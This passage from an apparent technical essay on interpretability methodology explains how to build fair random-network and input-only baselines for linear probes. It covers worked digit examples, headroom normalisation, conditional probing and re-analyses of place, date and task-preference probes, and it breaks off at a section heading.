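Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state how wide is wide enough. Take $d$ independent random features, scaled so that none exceeds $K$ in size, and $k$ quantities to decode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, some set of weights has a total mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ once

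$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

Here $R$ is a limit on how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input. Halving the permitted error doubles the required width. The result guarantees only that good weights exist, and a probe still needs enough training rows to find them. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, an untrained network's $R^2$ came close to 1 at a width of about 100.

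### Three digits in an untrained network

The number $100a+10b+c$ is a linear function of which digit stands in which place. Ten digits and three places make 30 combinations, such as "4 in the tens place". Suppose each combination has its own random vector, and the activation is the sum of the three vectors that apply. A linear probe recovers the number exactly if the dot product of its weights with each vector equals that digit's contribution to the number, for example 40 for "4 in the tens place" and 700 for "7 in the hundreds place". Such weights exist if the 30 vectors are linearly independent, which random vectors in 30 or more dimensions almost always are, so $R^2$ can be 1.

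With 4,096 dimensions, the vectors are also nearly perpendicular. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, note that the cosine between two random vectors is of order $d^{-1/2}$, which is 1/64 here. Each combination appears in about 80 of the 800 training integers, so a probe with a small λ can also decode the other 200 integers.

Now suppose each digit has the same vector wherever it stands. The activations for 123 and 321 are then identical, and the best prediction is the average over all orderings of the digits, which is $37(a+b+c)$. Each digit has a variance of 8.25, so

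$$R^2 = \frac{3\times 37^2\times 8.25}{(100^2+10^2+1^2)\times 8.25} = \frac{4107}{10101} = 0.41$$

No probe, linear or not, can do better with these activations.

An untrained transformer can fall between these two cases. If the prompt is just the three digits and random attention spreads evenly over the available tokens, then after one layer the activation at the last digit contains a random transformation of the average of the three digit vectors. It also contains the last digit's own vector, because each layer adds to what is already there. The probe can therefore tell $c$ apart from the other two digits, and its best prediction is $55(a+b)+c$.

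A second layer makes the order of the digits recoverable, even without any position encoding. Attention only looks backwards, so after the first layer the activation at the first digit depends on $a$ alone, and the one at the second digit on $a$ and $b$. Averaging the results of the first layer's attention over the three positions gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ weights in the ratio 11 : 5 : 2. This mixture, the even mixture and the last digit's own vector are together enough to solve for all three places. (The calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks and the rescaling between layers.)

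| What the activation contains | Best prediction | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the digit vectors | $37(a+b+c)$ | 0.41 |
| That sum and the last digit's own vector | $55(a+b)+c$ | 0.60 |
| Each digit with its place | $100a+10b+c$ | 1.00 |

### When each number is one token

If every number is a single token with its own random vector, the vectors for 412 and 413 are unrelated, and a probe can't decode numbers missing from its training data. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested both situations. They trained small neural networks to decode integers from various embeddings (vectors that represent words or numbers), using 80% of the integers in a range for training and the rest for testing. The table shows their errors for 0 to 999, averaged over five splits. The $R^2$ values are calculated from the squared error divided by the variance of the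 integers.

| Embedding | Root mean squared error | Approximate R² |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector for each number | 292.9 | −0.03 |
| Untrained recurrent network reading characters | 46.5 | 0.974 |
| BERT | 29.0 | 0.990 |
| GloVe | 13.8 | 0.998 |
| ELMo | 13.5 | 0.998 |
| Untrained convolutional network reading characters | 9.7 | 0.999 |

The untrained convolutional network beat all the general-purpose trained embeddings, and did so again on integers up to 9,999. ELMo also reads characters through a convolutional network, and Wallace and colleagues suspect that this design explains much of ELMo's success. BERT, which splits numbers into chunks, had about the same error as the probe in the earlier example that reads only the hundreds digit.

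GloVe assigns one vector to each whole number, so it should be compared with the baseline that assigns each number a random vector. The gap between the two is very large and must come from training. Anyone who compared GloVe only with the convolutional network would have concluded that training added nothing.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* ran a similar check on the embeddings of recent language models. Its probes recovered no numbers from random Gaussian vectors, so the near-exact recovery from the real embeddings can't come from the probe alone.

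Digit position also matters for convolutional networks, which need short numbers padded to a minimum length. Padding on the right puts the tens digit of 11 in the same position as the hundreds digit of 110. Wallace and colleagues found that padding on the left instead greatly reduced the error.

A random vector per number can give a high score if the same number appears in both training and test prompts, because the probe can learn the value that goes with each vector. A high baseline on single-token numbers is therefore a sign of leakage. He et al. fit probes to an untrained language model as a control, including on a task of choosing the greater of two numbers. For most of their probes, they kept all prompts with the same pair of numbers in one fold. But a number in the test fold, such as 64, can also appear in the training folds paired with other numbers, so a probe could learn a value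 for it from the untrained model's random activations. Ruling this out requires holding out individual numbers.

### Three ways to randomise a network

The usual baseline randomises every weight, but researchers can also keep part of what training produced. All three versions below use the original tokeniser, architecture and prompts.

| Version | What remains from training | What a gap measures |
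|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Nothing | The effect of training as a whole |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The token vectors | What the trained layers add to the token vectors |
| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | The set of weight values in each matrix | The arrangement of the weights |

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) fed trained word vectors into three kinds of random sentence encoder and compared these encoders with two trained ones on ten tasks. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent, which learns from labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but used older word vectors. One of the tasks, predicting how related two sentences are, has a continuous target. The correlations on that task were 0.861 for the best random encoder, 0.885 for InferSent and 0.858 for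 SkipThought.

Much of the trained encoders' apparent contribution therefore came from the word vectors. A baseline with random embeddings would have hidden this, because the encoders' apparent contribution would have included that of the word vectors.

Training changes both the size and the arrangement of the weights, and their size affects how large the activations are and how evenly attention spreads. A freshly initialised network differs from the trained one in both size and arrangement, while shuffling the trained weights keeps their values and changes only their arrangement. The researcher has to shuffle individual entries, because reordering whole hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, would leave the network's function unchanged.

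### Giving both networks the same chances

The procedure is simple:

1. Build the untrained network from the trained one's configuration, with the same tokeniser and initialisation rule.
2. Extract activations for the same prompts at the same layers and positions.
3. Use the same split, and choose λ, layer and position separately for each network on the validation data.
4. Repeat with several random seeds, and report the mean and spread of the baseline.

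Using the same ridge penalty λ for trained and untrained networks can create a large part of the gap between their scores. Kutluozen and colleagues decoded the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes from DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. With a fixed penalty, the $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the untrained one. When cross-validation chose the penalty, the untrained network reached 0.66. The trained network still scored about 1.4 times as high, but the gap was roughly halved. The fixed penalty hurt the untrained network more because its activations vary less, and a ridge penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance components the most.

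Comparing trained and untrained networks at the same layer can be just as unfair. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to read parts of speech from two-layer recurrent networks. At the second layer, the best-trained language models reached 97% accuracy and an untrained network about 90.5%. But the untrained network reached 93.8% at its first layer. Using the second layer for both would have widened the gap from about 3 points to more than 6.

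A random baseline's width affects its score because a wider random map preserves more information about its input. On the relatedness task, Wieting and Kiela's pooled 300-dimensional word vectors had a correlation of 0.802. Randomly projecting the word vectors to 4,096 dimensions before pooling raised it to 0.855. Comparing the 4,096-dimensional InferSent with only the 300-dimensional baseline would have greatly exaggerated InferSent's advantage.

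Each seed gives a different random network, so a single seed could give an unusually high or low score. Over Wieting and Kiela's five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for most encoders on the relatedness task but 1.1 points for one random encoder on a question-type task. A researcher who wants a p-value can rank the trained network's score among the random ones, as in a permutation test. If the trained network beats all five random networks, the p-value is $1/6$, and reaching 0.05 requires beating 19. In most studies, the gap between the trained and random scores relative to the spread across seeds is more informative than the p-value.

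*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) follows much of this procedure for transformers that process optical pulse signals. It chooses λ between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{6}$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, uses two or three random networks per model, and reports the median difference in $R^2$ over tasks. For one model, the random networks are the exact starting points of the training runs, the closest match available.

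The benchmark drops 30 of its 45 regression tasks because no version of one trained model family had a positive $R^2$ on them. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it would also remove any task on which only the random networks succeeded, so it can bias the comparison in favor of trained networks.

### The number of training rows

Zhang and Bowman's best-known result is that the gap between trained and random networks depends heavily on how much data the probe is trained on. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy at the first recurrent layer. The trained network is a language model trained on 63 million sentences, and the last column shows the accuracy from giving each word its most frequent tag.

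| Share of the tagged sentences | Untrained network | Trained network | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

Training the network appears to add 3 points when the classifier has all the data, but adds 20 when it has only 1%. With that little data, the untrained network also does worse than the simple tag rule. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a classifier with plenty of data can identify the neighbouring words from random activations and memorise which tags go with which combinations. In support of this, classifiers identified neighbouring words better from untrained networks than from any trained one.

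The same should happen with magnitudes. In the three-digit example with random vectors, the probe has to learn a value for every digit in every place, so 20 training integers are too few. If training the network had produced one strong direction for the number's size, 20 might be plenty. Scoring both networks at several probe training-set sizes takes little compute and can reveal a difference that doesn't appear with the full dataset.

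### Random projections of trained activations

Some analyses multiply a trained network's activations by a random matrix $M$. This is useful for reducing thousands of columns to a few hundred, but the result still contains what the network learned, so it isn't a random-network baseline.

If $M$ is square and invertible, an unpenalised probe can undo it completely. Replacing the weights $w$ with $M^{-1}w$ gives

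$$a^\top M\,(M^{-1}w) = a^\top w$$

so every prediction stays the same. The "baseline" would match the trained network's score however much training had contributed. Projecting to fewer dimensions loses some information, but whatever remains is still trained information.

Wieting and Kiela projected the outputs of trained encoders to 24,576 dimensions to compare them with random encoders of that width, which is a legitimate use of projection. InferSent's correlation on the relatedness task fell from 0.885 to 0.795. A purely linear expansion loses no information, so a drop like this probably reflects the difficulty of fitting a predictor to so many columns.

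### What a gap shows, and what a tie leaves open

If a trained network scores higher than a well-matched untrained one, training made the quantity easier to read with that kind of probe. In Kutluozen and colleagues' scenes, the gap was largest for the animals, which are small and almost lost in an untrained network's activations. The gap varies between datasets. On one standard image dataset, $R^2$ was 0.42 for the trained network and 0.16 for the untrained one, and on a second it was 0.85 and 0.61. On 3D Shapes, the two networks tied.

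The interpretation of a gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on the target. A number in the prompt is available to any network that preserves its input. A person's birth year usually isn't in the prompt, so a probe on an untrained network can use only hints in the name, and a probe on a trained network that has stored any information about the person should do better. Such a gap shows that training stored relevant information, but not that the layers computed anything, since the trained word vectors alone might be enough.

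Trained and untrained networks may score the same because both scores are close to the maximum. For numbers of two to ten digits on a logarithmic scale, the number of digits alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.99, and adding the first digit raises it to about 0.9998. If an untrained network preserves those two features, no trained network can beat it by a visible margin. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports an $R^2$ above 0.998 on synthetic numerals. This score is also close to the maximum, so without a random-network baseline it can't show that training helped.

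A tie also doesn't show that the trained network lacks or ignores the quantity. Wallace and colleagues studied NAQANet, a question-answering model that scored 89 out of 100 on questions asking which of two quantities is larger, against 49 on all questions. Yet its embeddings gave an error of 14.2 on integers up to 999, which is worse than the 9.7 of the untrained convolutional network. Anyone who relied on the baseline would have inferred that NAQANet hadn't learned about numbers, although it answered such questions well. (Without the GloVe vectors, the model's embeddings had an error of only 5.3.)

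Harder train-test splits can reveal differences between networks that score the same on a random split. If a researcher holds out the 900s, a probe on random digit vectors fails as described earlier, whereas a probe on a trained network with a true number line would extrapolate past 899. Kutluozen and colleagues made a similar comparison by fitting the probe to scenes in one drawing style and testing it on another. The average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one, whose scores for animals fell to zero or below.

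They also propose *reverse predictivity*, which predicts the activations from the quantities and measures the share of the activations' variance explained. If the 30 digit-place combinations have random vectors that are perpendicular and equal in length, the activations vary equally in 27 directions, and the number accounts for one of them. The probe's $R^2$ is 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is $1/27$, or about 0.04. For DINOv3, the reverse $R^2$ was 0.02 before training and 0.18 after.

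This measure has its own flaws. On the two image sets where decoding from the trained network was more accurate, the trained network had a lower reverse $R^2$ than the untrained network, whose activations varied in only a few directions. A network can also represent a quantity accurately in a direction with little variance, which gives a low reverse $R^2$ even if later layers depend on that direction.

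## Baselines computed from the input alone

An *input-only baseline* predicts the same target from simple features of the input, without using the network's activations. It shows how much of the target was already plain in the text, whereas comparing the network with an untrained copy measures the effect of training.

For the integers from 0 to 999, a baseline computed from the digits alone scores perfectly, so no probe can beat it. For facts about the world, the clues in the input are less obvious. A person's first name can hint at their birth year because names go in and out of fashion, and a town's name often indicates its country.

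### Building a fair baseline

Researchers should choose the baseline's features before they see any probe scores. Otherwise they may stop improving the baseline as soon as the probe clearly outperforms it. If several sets of features are defensible, Garg recommends reporting a nested series, in which each set contains the previous one, so that readers can see how the choice affects the conclusion.

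The baseline also needs as much tuning as the probe. Garg's standard procedure fits the same four regressors to the baseline features and to the activations: ridge regression with 21 penalties, a neural network, and two versions of gradient boosting (which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees).

The probe and the baseline must also use the same rows, split and text. In their study of places and dates, Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the activation wouldn't come from the name of a state. The state is still in the prompt, so the baseline's input must include it too. When Garg rechecked this study, the strings matched the originals token for token on all 186,669 rows. Garg also refitted one of the published probes and got an R² of 0.218, against 0.219 in the original.

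### From text length to a text encoder

The usual options differ in how much knowledge they bring from outside the probe's training data.

| Features | What the baseline can use | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Length and word frequency | Long names, rare words, number of digits | Word counts at most |
| N-grams | Spelling and wording | None |
| Static word vectors | Which words tend to occur together | Associations from a large corpus |
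| A separate text encoder | The meaning of whole phrases | Whatever the encoder has learned |

An n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring characters or words. The character 3-grams of "Bronx" are "Bro", "ron" and "onx". A static word vector is a list of numbers that an algorithm computes once for each word, based on the words that occur near it in a large corpus, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". To represent a name or a sentence, researchers average the vectors of its words. A text encoder is a neural network that turns a passage into one vector and takes word order and context into account.

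A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. *World Properties without World Models*, a preprint by Elan Barenholtz, describes a yes/no task of using activations to separate sentences about pain from matched controls. The best baseline built on surface features such as keywords had an AUC of 0.73, and an independent review concluded that the separation didn't come from vocabulary. But averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. Word vectors also recognised emotions, with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion, since a story can leave out that name and still contain the words that usually accompany it.

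### The place and date probes

The most thorough tests of input-only baselines on continuous targets concern the place and date probes of Gurnee and Tegmark, who wanted to know whether language models learn only correlations or also a coherent model of the world. They collected names of places in the world, the United States and New York City, along with names of historical figures, titles of artworks, and news headlines. They ran each one through the Llama-2 models and used ridge regression to decode its coordinates or date from the activation at the last token.

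For world places, the R² was 0.88 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 with the 70-billion one. New York City had the lowest scores, 0.22 and 0.36, but because they rose with model size, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. Neural-network probes did little better than linear ones.

They also described how a high score could mislead. Suppose the activations contain only a separate direction for each country. A probe can then weight each direction by that country's latitude, which places every town at the centre of its country. Here the network represents only which country a town is in, and the geography comes from the probe's training targets.

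Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country, borough or century at a time and measured the *proximity error*, which is the share of other items decoded closer to an item's true position than the item itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for held-out countries and from 0.26 to 0.43 for held-out boroughs, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 for held-out centuries. The probe put held-out countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, since the network could also have features for regions larger than countries.

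They didn't compare these scores with a text baseline. They mentioned earlier work on decoding locations from word vectors, but considered it limited because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg places each probe score between two reference points. Let $T$ be the target, $O$ the restricted information that the baseline may use, and $I$ everything the network receives. The *floor* and the *ceiling* are the highest R² that any predictor could reach from $O$ and from $I$:

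$$\rho_O^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)$ is the variance that remains among items with the same $O$. The difference $\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2$ is the *headroom*, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}$$

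where $R_H^2$ is the probe's own score. Despite the name, a probe can score below the floor, if the activations have lost something that the baseline uses.

Garg applied this to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. In one dataset the probe had an R² of 0.81, but a baseline that used only measurement depth reached 0.60. In another the probe scored 0.57 and the baseline 0.13. The shares of headroom were 57% and 52%, much closer together than the raw scores.

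The headroom can shrink because the floor rises when the target no longer depends on anything beyond $O$, or because the ceiling falls when the input no longer contains information about what the target depends on.

Garg's main experiment tests this on artificial data, for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. Each example is a *meta-analysis*, which combines several studies of the same effect. Study $i$ reports an estimate and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the network never receives. Garg trained small transformers to predict the average effect, then decoded

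$$\log S_1 = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}$$

which measures how much the studies jointly reveal about it. The restricted information was the sampling variances. The full information added the estimates, whose scatter gives clues about $\tau^2$.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance typically made up 71% of a study's total variance instead of 31%. The table gives the results for the largest transformer.

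| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The ceiling fell even further than R², because the estimates now contained less information about $\tau^2$, so the drop in R² is not evidence that the activations became less informative. The share recovered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, which is well within the variation between training runs. For $\tau^2$ itself, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the share recovered was 0.84 and 0.85.

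Although the share was stable across both kinds of data, the network's prediction error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal predictor with access to $\tau^2$. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since the network has to infer $\tau^2$ from worse evidence, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

The share also depends on how well the researcher estimates the ceiling. When Garg used only linear regressions, the estimated ceiling on the original data was 0.63 instead of 0.82, and the share rose to 0.95. The same linear probe would have recovered about 0.73 measured against the exact ceiling and floor. Underestimating the floor also inflates the share, so a high value may only mean that the researcher underestimated the ceiling or the floor.

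### A spelling baseline for places and dates

For Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, Garg fitted a regressor to counts of all runs of two to four characters in each name or headline. The floor is this regressor's R² on the original split. A town's name doesn't determine its location without outside knowledge, so the ceiling is unknown and Garg set it to 1.

| Dataset | Floor | Probe R² (7B / 70B) | Share of headroom (7B / 70B) |
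|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

A ceiling of 1 is probably too high, which lowers the positive shares. A better text baseline would raise the floor and lower them further. Even with these uncertainties, the world-scale probes clearly outperform spelling.

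In New York City, neither model's score is above the spelling floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score lies inside the interval and the smaller model's lies below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which is enough to explain the published scores. The weak result for held-out boroughs is consistent with this explanation. Spelling probably didn't do so well just because some of Garg's regressors are nonlinear, since Gurnee and Tegmark's neural-network probes reached only 0.20 and 0.31 on the same data.

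The choice of baseline features matters most when the input completely determines the target. Garg also rechecked probes that read the state of an Othello board from a network trained on lists of moves. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A baseline that used only a square's position and the move number predicted the square's state (black, white or empty) with 62% accuracy. Adding information about recent moves raised the accuracy to 66%, and adding who had placed a disc on the square raised it to 80%. None of these baselines worked out any flips. A nonlinear probe with 89% accuracy therefore recovered 72%, 68% or 45% of the headroom, depending on the baseline.

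A linear probe was 74% accurate, which is worse than the richest baseline. But when the labels were "mine" and "theirs" relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom. The second result is much better evidence that the activations contain the results of the flips.

The share becomes unstable when the baseline score is close to the ceiling. Probes for a simulated user's education level were 96% accurate, and a baseline using only the wording of the conversation was 97% accurate. That difference of about one point produced a share of −0.24. Because the conversations had been written to reveal such attributes, the test could not show whether the network represents its user. In such cases it's better to report the two raw scores and look for data that is harder for the baseline.

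Harder data can also favour the probe over the baseline. Published probes that classify statements as true or false were trained on comparisons of numbers and were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Garg's wording baseline, trained and tested in the same way, was 49% accurate, which is about chance.

### Adding the activations to the baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide a real contribution. Suppose a target is the sum of two unrelated parts, $u$ and $v$, with equal variance, and the baseline contains only $u$.

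| What the activations contain | Baseline R² | Probe R² | R² with both | Gain from adding the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $u$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only $v$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In both cases the probe and the baseline tie, but activations that contain $v$ supply what the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) therefore proposes fitting one predictor to the baseline features alone and another to the baseline features and activations together. The difference between their scores is the conditional gain, which for a continuous target is the increase in R².

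Their case study tested Hewitt and Liang's idea that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer because word identity is easier to read there. Subtracting the word vectors' score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits of extra information about coarse parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which means that much of the gap between the layers came from information the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger network, conditional probing showed that part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors survived into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

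The conditional gain doesn't account for how much gain was possible, so it can fall because the representation is worse or because the data are less informative. In Garg's meta-analysis experiment, it fell from 0.58 to 0.31 with linear regressions. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain divided by the headroom stayed at 0.95.

Conditional probing would be especially useful for the New York places. Even with a score below the floor, the smaller model's last-token activation may have gained information about location while losing some borough names and numbers. Garg ran conditional probes on the meta-analyses and the Othello network but not on the places, so the question is still open.

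With ridge regression, the researcher has to put the static vectors and the activations on comparable scales, or the penalty will affect one set more than the other. Barenholtz did this by dividing each set by its average standard deviation before joining them. Joining static vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations raised R² by at most 0.01 for places and years of death. The activations already contained nearly everything useful in the static vectors, so simple subtraction and conditional probing give almost the same result here.

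### Static word vectors and coarse sorting

Barenholtz used the original train-test split for world places and historical figures, but replaced the activations with averaged word vectors. Three standard sets of vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death, while Llama-2-7B's activations gave about 0.88 and 0.78. Averaging the model's own input embeddings over all the tokens in a name gave 0.52 to 0.60, so most of the model's advantage over word vectors comes from later processing.

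Barenholtz argues that this advantage consists mostly of coarse sorting. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in years of death, and differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude. Within centuries, the decoded and true years correlate at only 0.12 for Llama-2-7B.

That correlation is less damaging than it looks. As explained earlier, a calibrated probe pulls values toward the mean by a factor of $R^2$ and adds an error with a variance of $R^2(1-R^2)$ times the target's. Suppose this error is equally large everywhere and unrelated to the century, as it would be on a blurred but continuous timeline. If a share $w$ of the target's variance lies within groups, the expected within-group correlation is

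$$r_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 w}{R^2 w + 1-R^2}}$$

For Llama-2-7B, $w$ is 0.004 and $R^2$ is 0.78, which gives 0.12. The table compares this formula with Barenholtz's results.

| Representation | Within centuries, expected | Found | Latitude within countries, expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
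| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

A blurred timeline would produce the same results for years, so they can't show that the activations contain only the century. A typical error of about a hundred years makes it impossible to order people well within a century. The argument is stronger for places, because every representation orders them less well within countries than a uniformly blurred map would.

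The probe may be partly responsible for the weak correlations within countries. Because so little of the variance lies within countries, using fine detail would do little to reduce the squared error that the probe minimises. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a country label could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. So the activations contain more local geography than the main probe extracts. Some of it is also in the word vectors, since removing what they could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39.

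Barenholtz also held out whole continents, and R² was negative for every representation. With Llama-2-7B, it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the median longitude error was about 152 degrees when the Americas were held out. The probe therefore had not found a fixed global coordinate system. But R² also falls when a continent's internal layout is right and its position is wrong, the kind of error Gurnee and Tegmark saw with countries.

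To test how well years could be decoded, Barenholtz held out five blocks with equal numbers of people. Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19, Pythia 0.11, and the word vectors −0.11 and −0.16. Zero is too strict a baseline here because leaving out a block shifts the training mean away from it. If 80% of the variance lies between the blocks, always predicting the training mean scores −0.45. Even the word vectors probably did better than that, and the language models clearly outperformed the word vectors.

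### Vectors for the right Paris

Averaging word vectors gives two towns with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. Its training algorithm uses the words around links to an article and the other articles linked with that article. These vectors were available for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures.

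The table uses only these items. The shares of headroom can be calculated from Barenholtz's scores if the maximum score is 1. Llama-2-7B's own R² is about 0.90 for coordinates and 0.82 for year of death.

| Baseline | R², coordinates | Llama-2-7B's share of headroom | R², year of death | Llama-2-7B's share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over words | 0.52 | 78% | 0.54 | 61% |
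| fastText, averaged over words | 0.61 | 73% | 0.62 | 53% |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over words | 0.64 | 71% | 0.65 | 49% |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 50% | 0.80 | 10% |

For year of death, the entity vectors almost eliminate Llama-2-7B's advantage. For coordinates, they match the R² of Pythia-2.8B, but their median error is 2,448 kilometres, compared with 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama-2-7B. Pythia is usually much more accurate at locating a town, so the equal R² suggests that it also makes more very large errors.

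The comparison also favours the entity vectors because they start with the correct identity of each place or person, which a language model has to infer from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, as does the place dataset, which gives them a second advantage. Barenholtz calls them an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding once the identity is known.

### Two readings of the same map

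Garg concludes that most of what remains above the spelling floor for world places reflects information beyond the names. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in finding the right country. These conclusions are compatible, because a predictor can recover most of the headroom by identifying only the country. If it put every place at the average position of its country, it would have an R² of about 0.96 and so recover 90% of the headroom above Garg's floor of 0.61.

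In both studies, the world-scale probes beat simple text baselines, but those baselines still account for more than half of the raw score. The evidence is weaker at smaller scales, in New York City for Garg and within countries for Barenholtz. Neither study tests whether the networks use the decoded information.

Surprisingly, spelling did slightly better than the averaged word vectors, reaching an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for historical figures. Spelling features cover every name, whereas 8% to 15% of place names had no word vector, and Garg could choose from several kinds of regressor while Barenholtz used only ridge regression. Features that bring in more outside knowledge don't always score higher, so it's worth running more than one baseline. Combining spelling and word vectors might score higher still, but neither study tried it.

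Both are single-author preprints from 2026, and their exact baseline scores need independent checks. Each closely reproduced at least one published probe score, which makes a mistake in the basic set-up less likely.

### When the baseline is itself a strong model

If a separate text encoder, the strongest baseline in the earlier list, matches the probe, the encoder may represent the quantity too, so the match does not show that the model lacks that information. A second copy of Llama-2, used as the baseline, would match the first perfectly, but that would not show that Llama-2 contains no geography.

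Hewitt and colleagues use encryption as a comparison. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but a simple predictor can't use it. Decrypting the document makes that information usable without adding any. A text encoder does something similar when it turns a name into a vector from which a linear probe can read a location. The probe's score therefore depends on the encoder's processing and can't be treated as a measure of what was readily available in the text.

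The objection also applies to static vectors, though less strongly. If "represents" means only that a simple probe can decode the quantity, then Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors represent geography, since a linear probe can decode the coordinates of new places from them. In that sense, the baseline doesn't refute the claim about Llama-2, but the claim is modest, because fixed vectors with no layers of processing satisfy it too. Anyone who means more by a "world model" has to name something that such vectors can't do. Barenholtz accepts that language models may have one and argues only that decoding scores and success on new items don't establish it.

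The choice of baseline depends on the claim. Length and n-gram baselines test whether the network adds anything to the surface of the text, and static word vectors test whether it adds anything to fixed word associations. A separate text encoder tests whether the quantity is easier to decode from this network than from another one. If the two perform equally well, that refutes only the claim that this network makes the quantity easier to decode. Neither Garg nor Barenholtz tested a separate text encoder on the place and date data.

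Better test items can avoid part of the problem. Barenholtz suggests items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would imply. For option values, a researcher could write two prompts that give the model opposite preferences between the same options. A baseline that uses only the text of the options gives the same prediction under both prompts, so it can't predict the reversal. If the decoded values reverse, they depend at least partly on the rest of the prompt.

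## One published result checked step by step

Gilg and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a probe for how much a language model values tasks, and they published enough detail for a reader to check the result at every step.

The study exists in two versions with different numbers. The first write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, mainly covers the open model Gemma-3-27B. The later paper uses a smaller pool of 6,000 tasks and adds a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

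| | Write-up, Gemma | Paper, Gemma | Paper, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Test tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Topics | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Correlation on held-out tasks | 0.86 | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation with topics held out | 0.82 | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The paper's 5,000 training tasks include 1,000 for choosing the ridge penalty. The write-up used 2,000 further tasks for that.

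### From choices to a utility for each task

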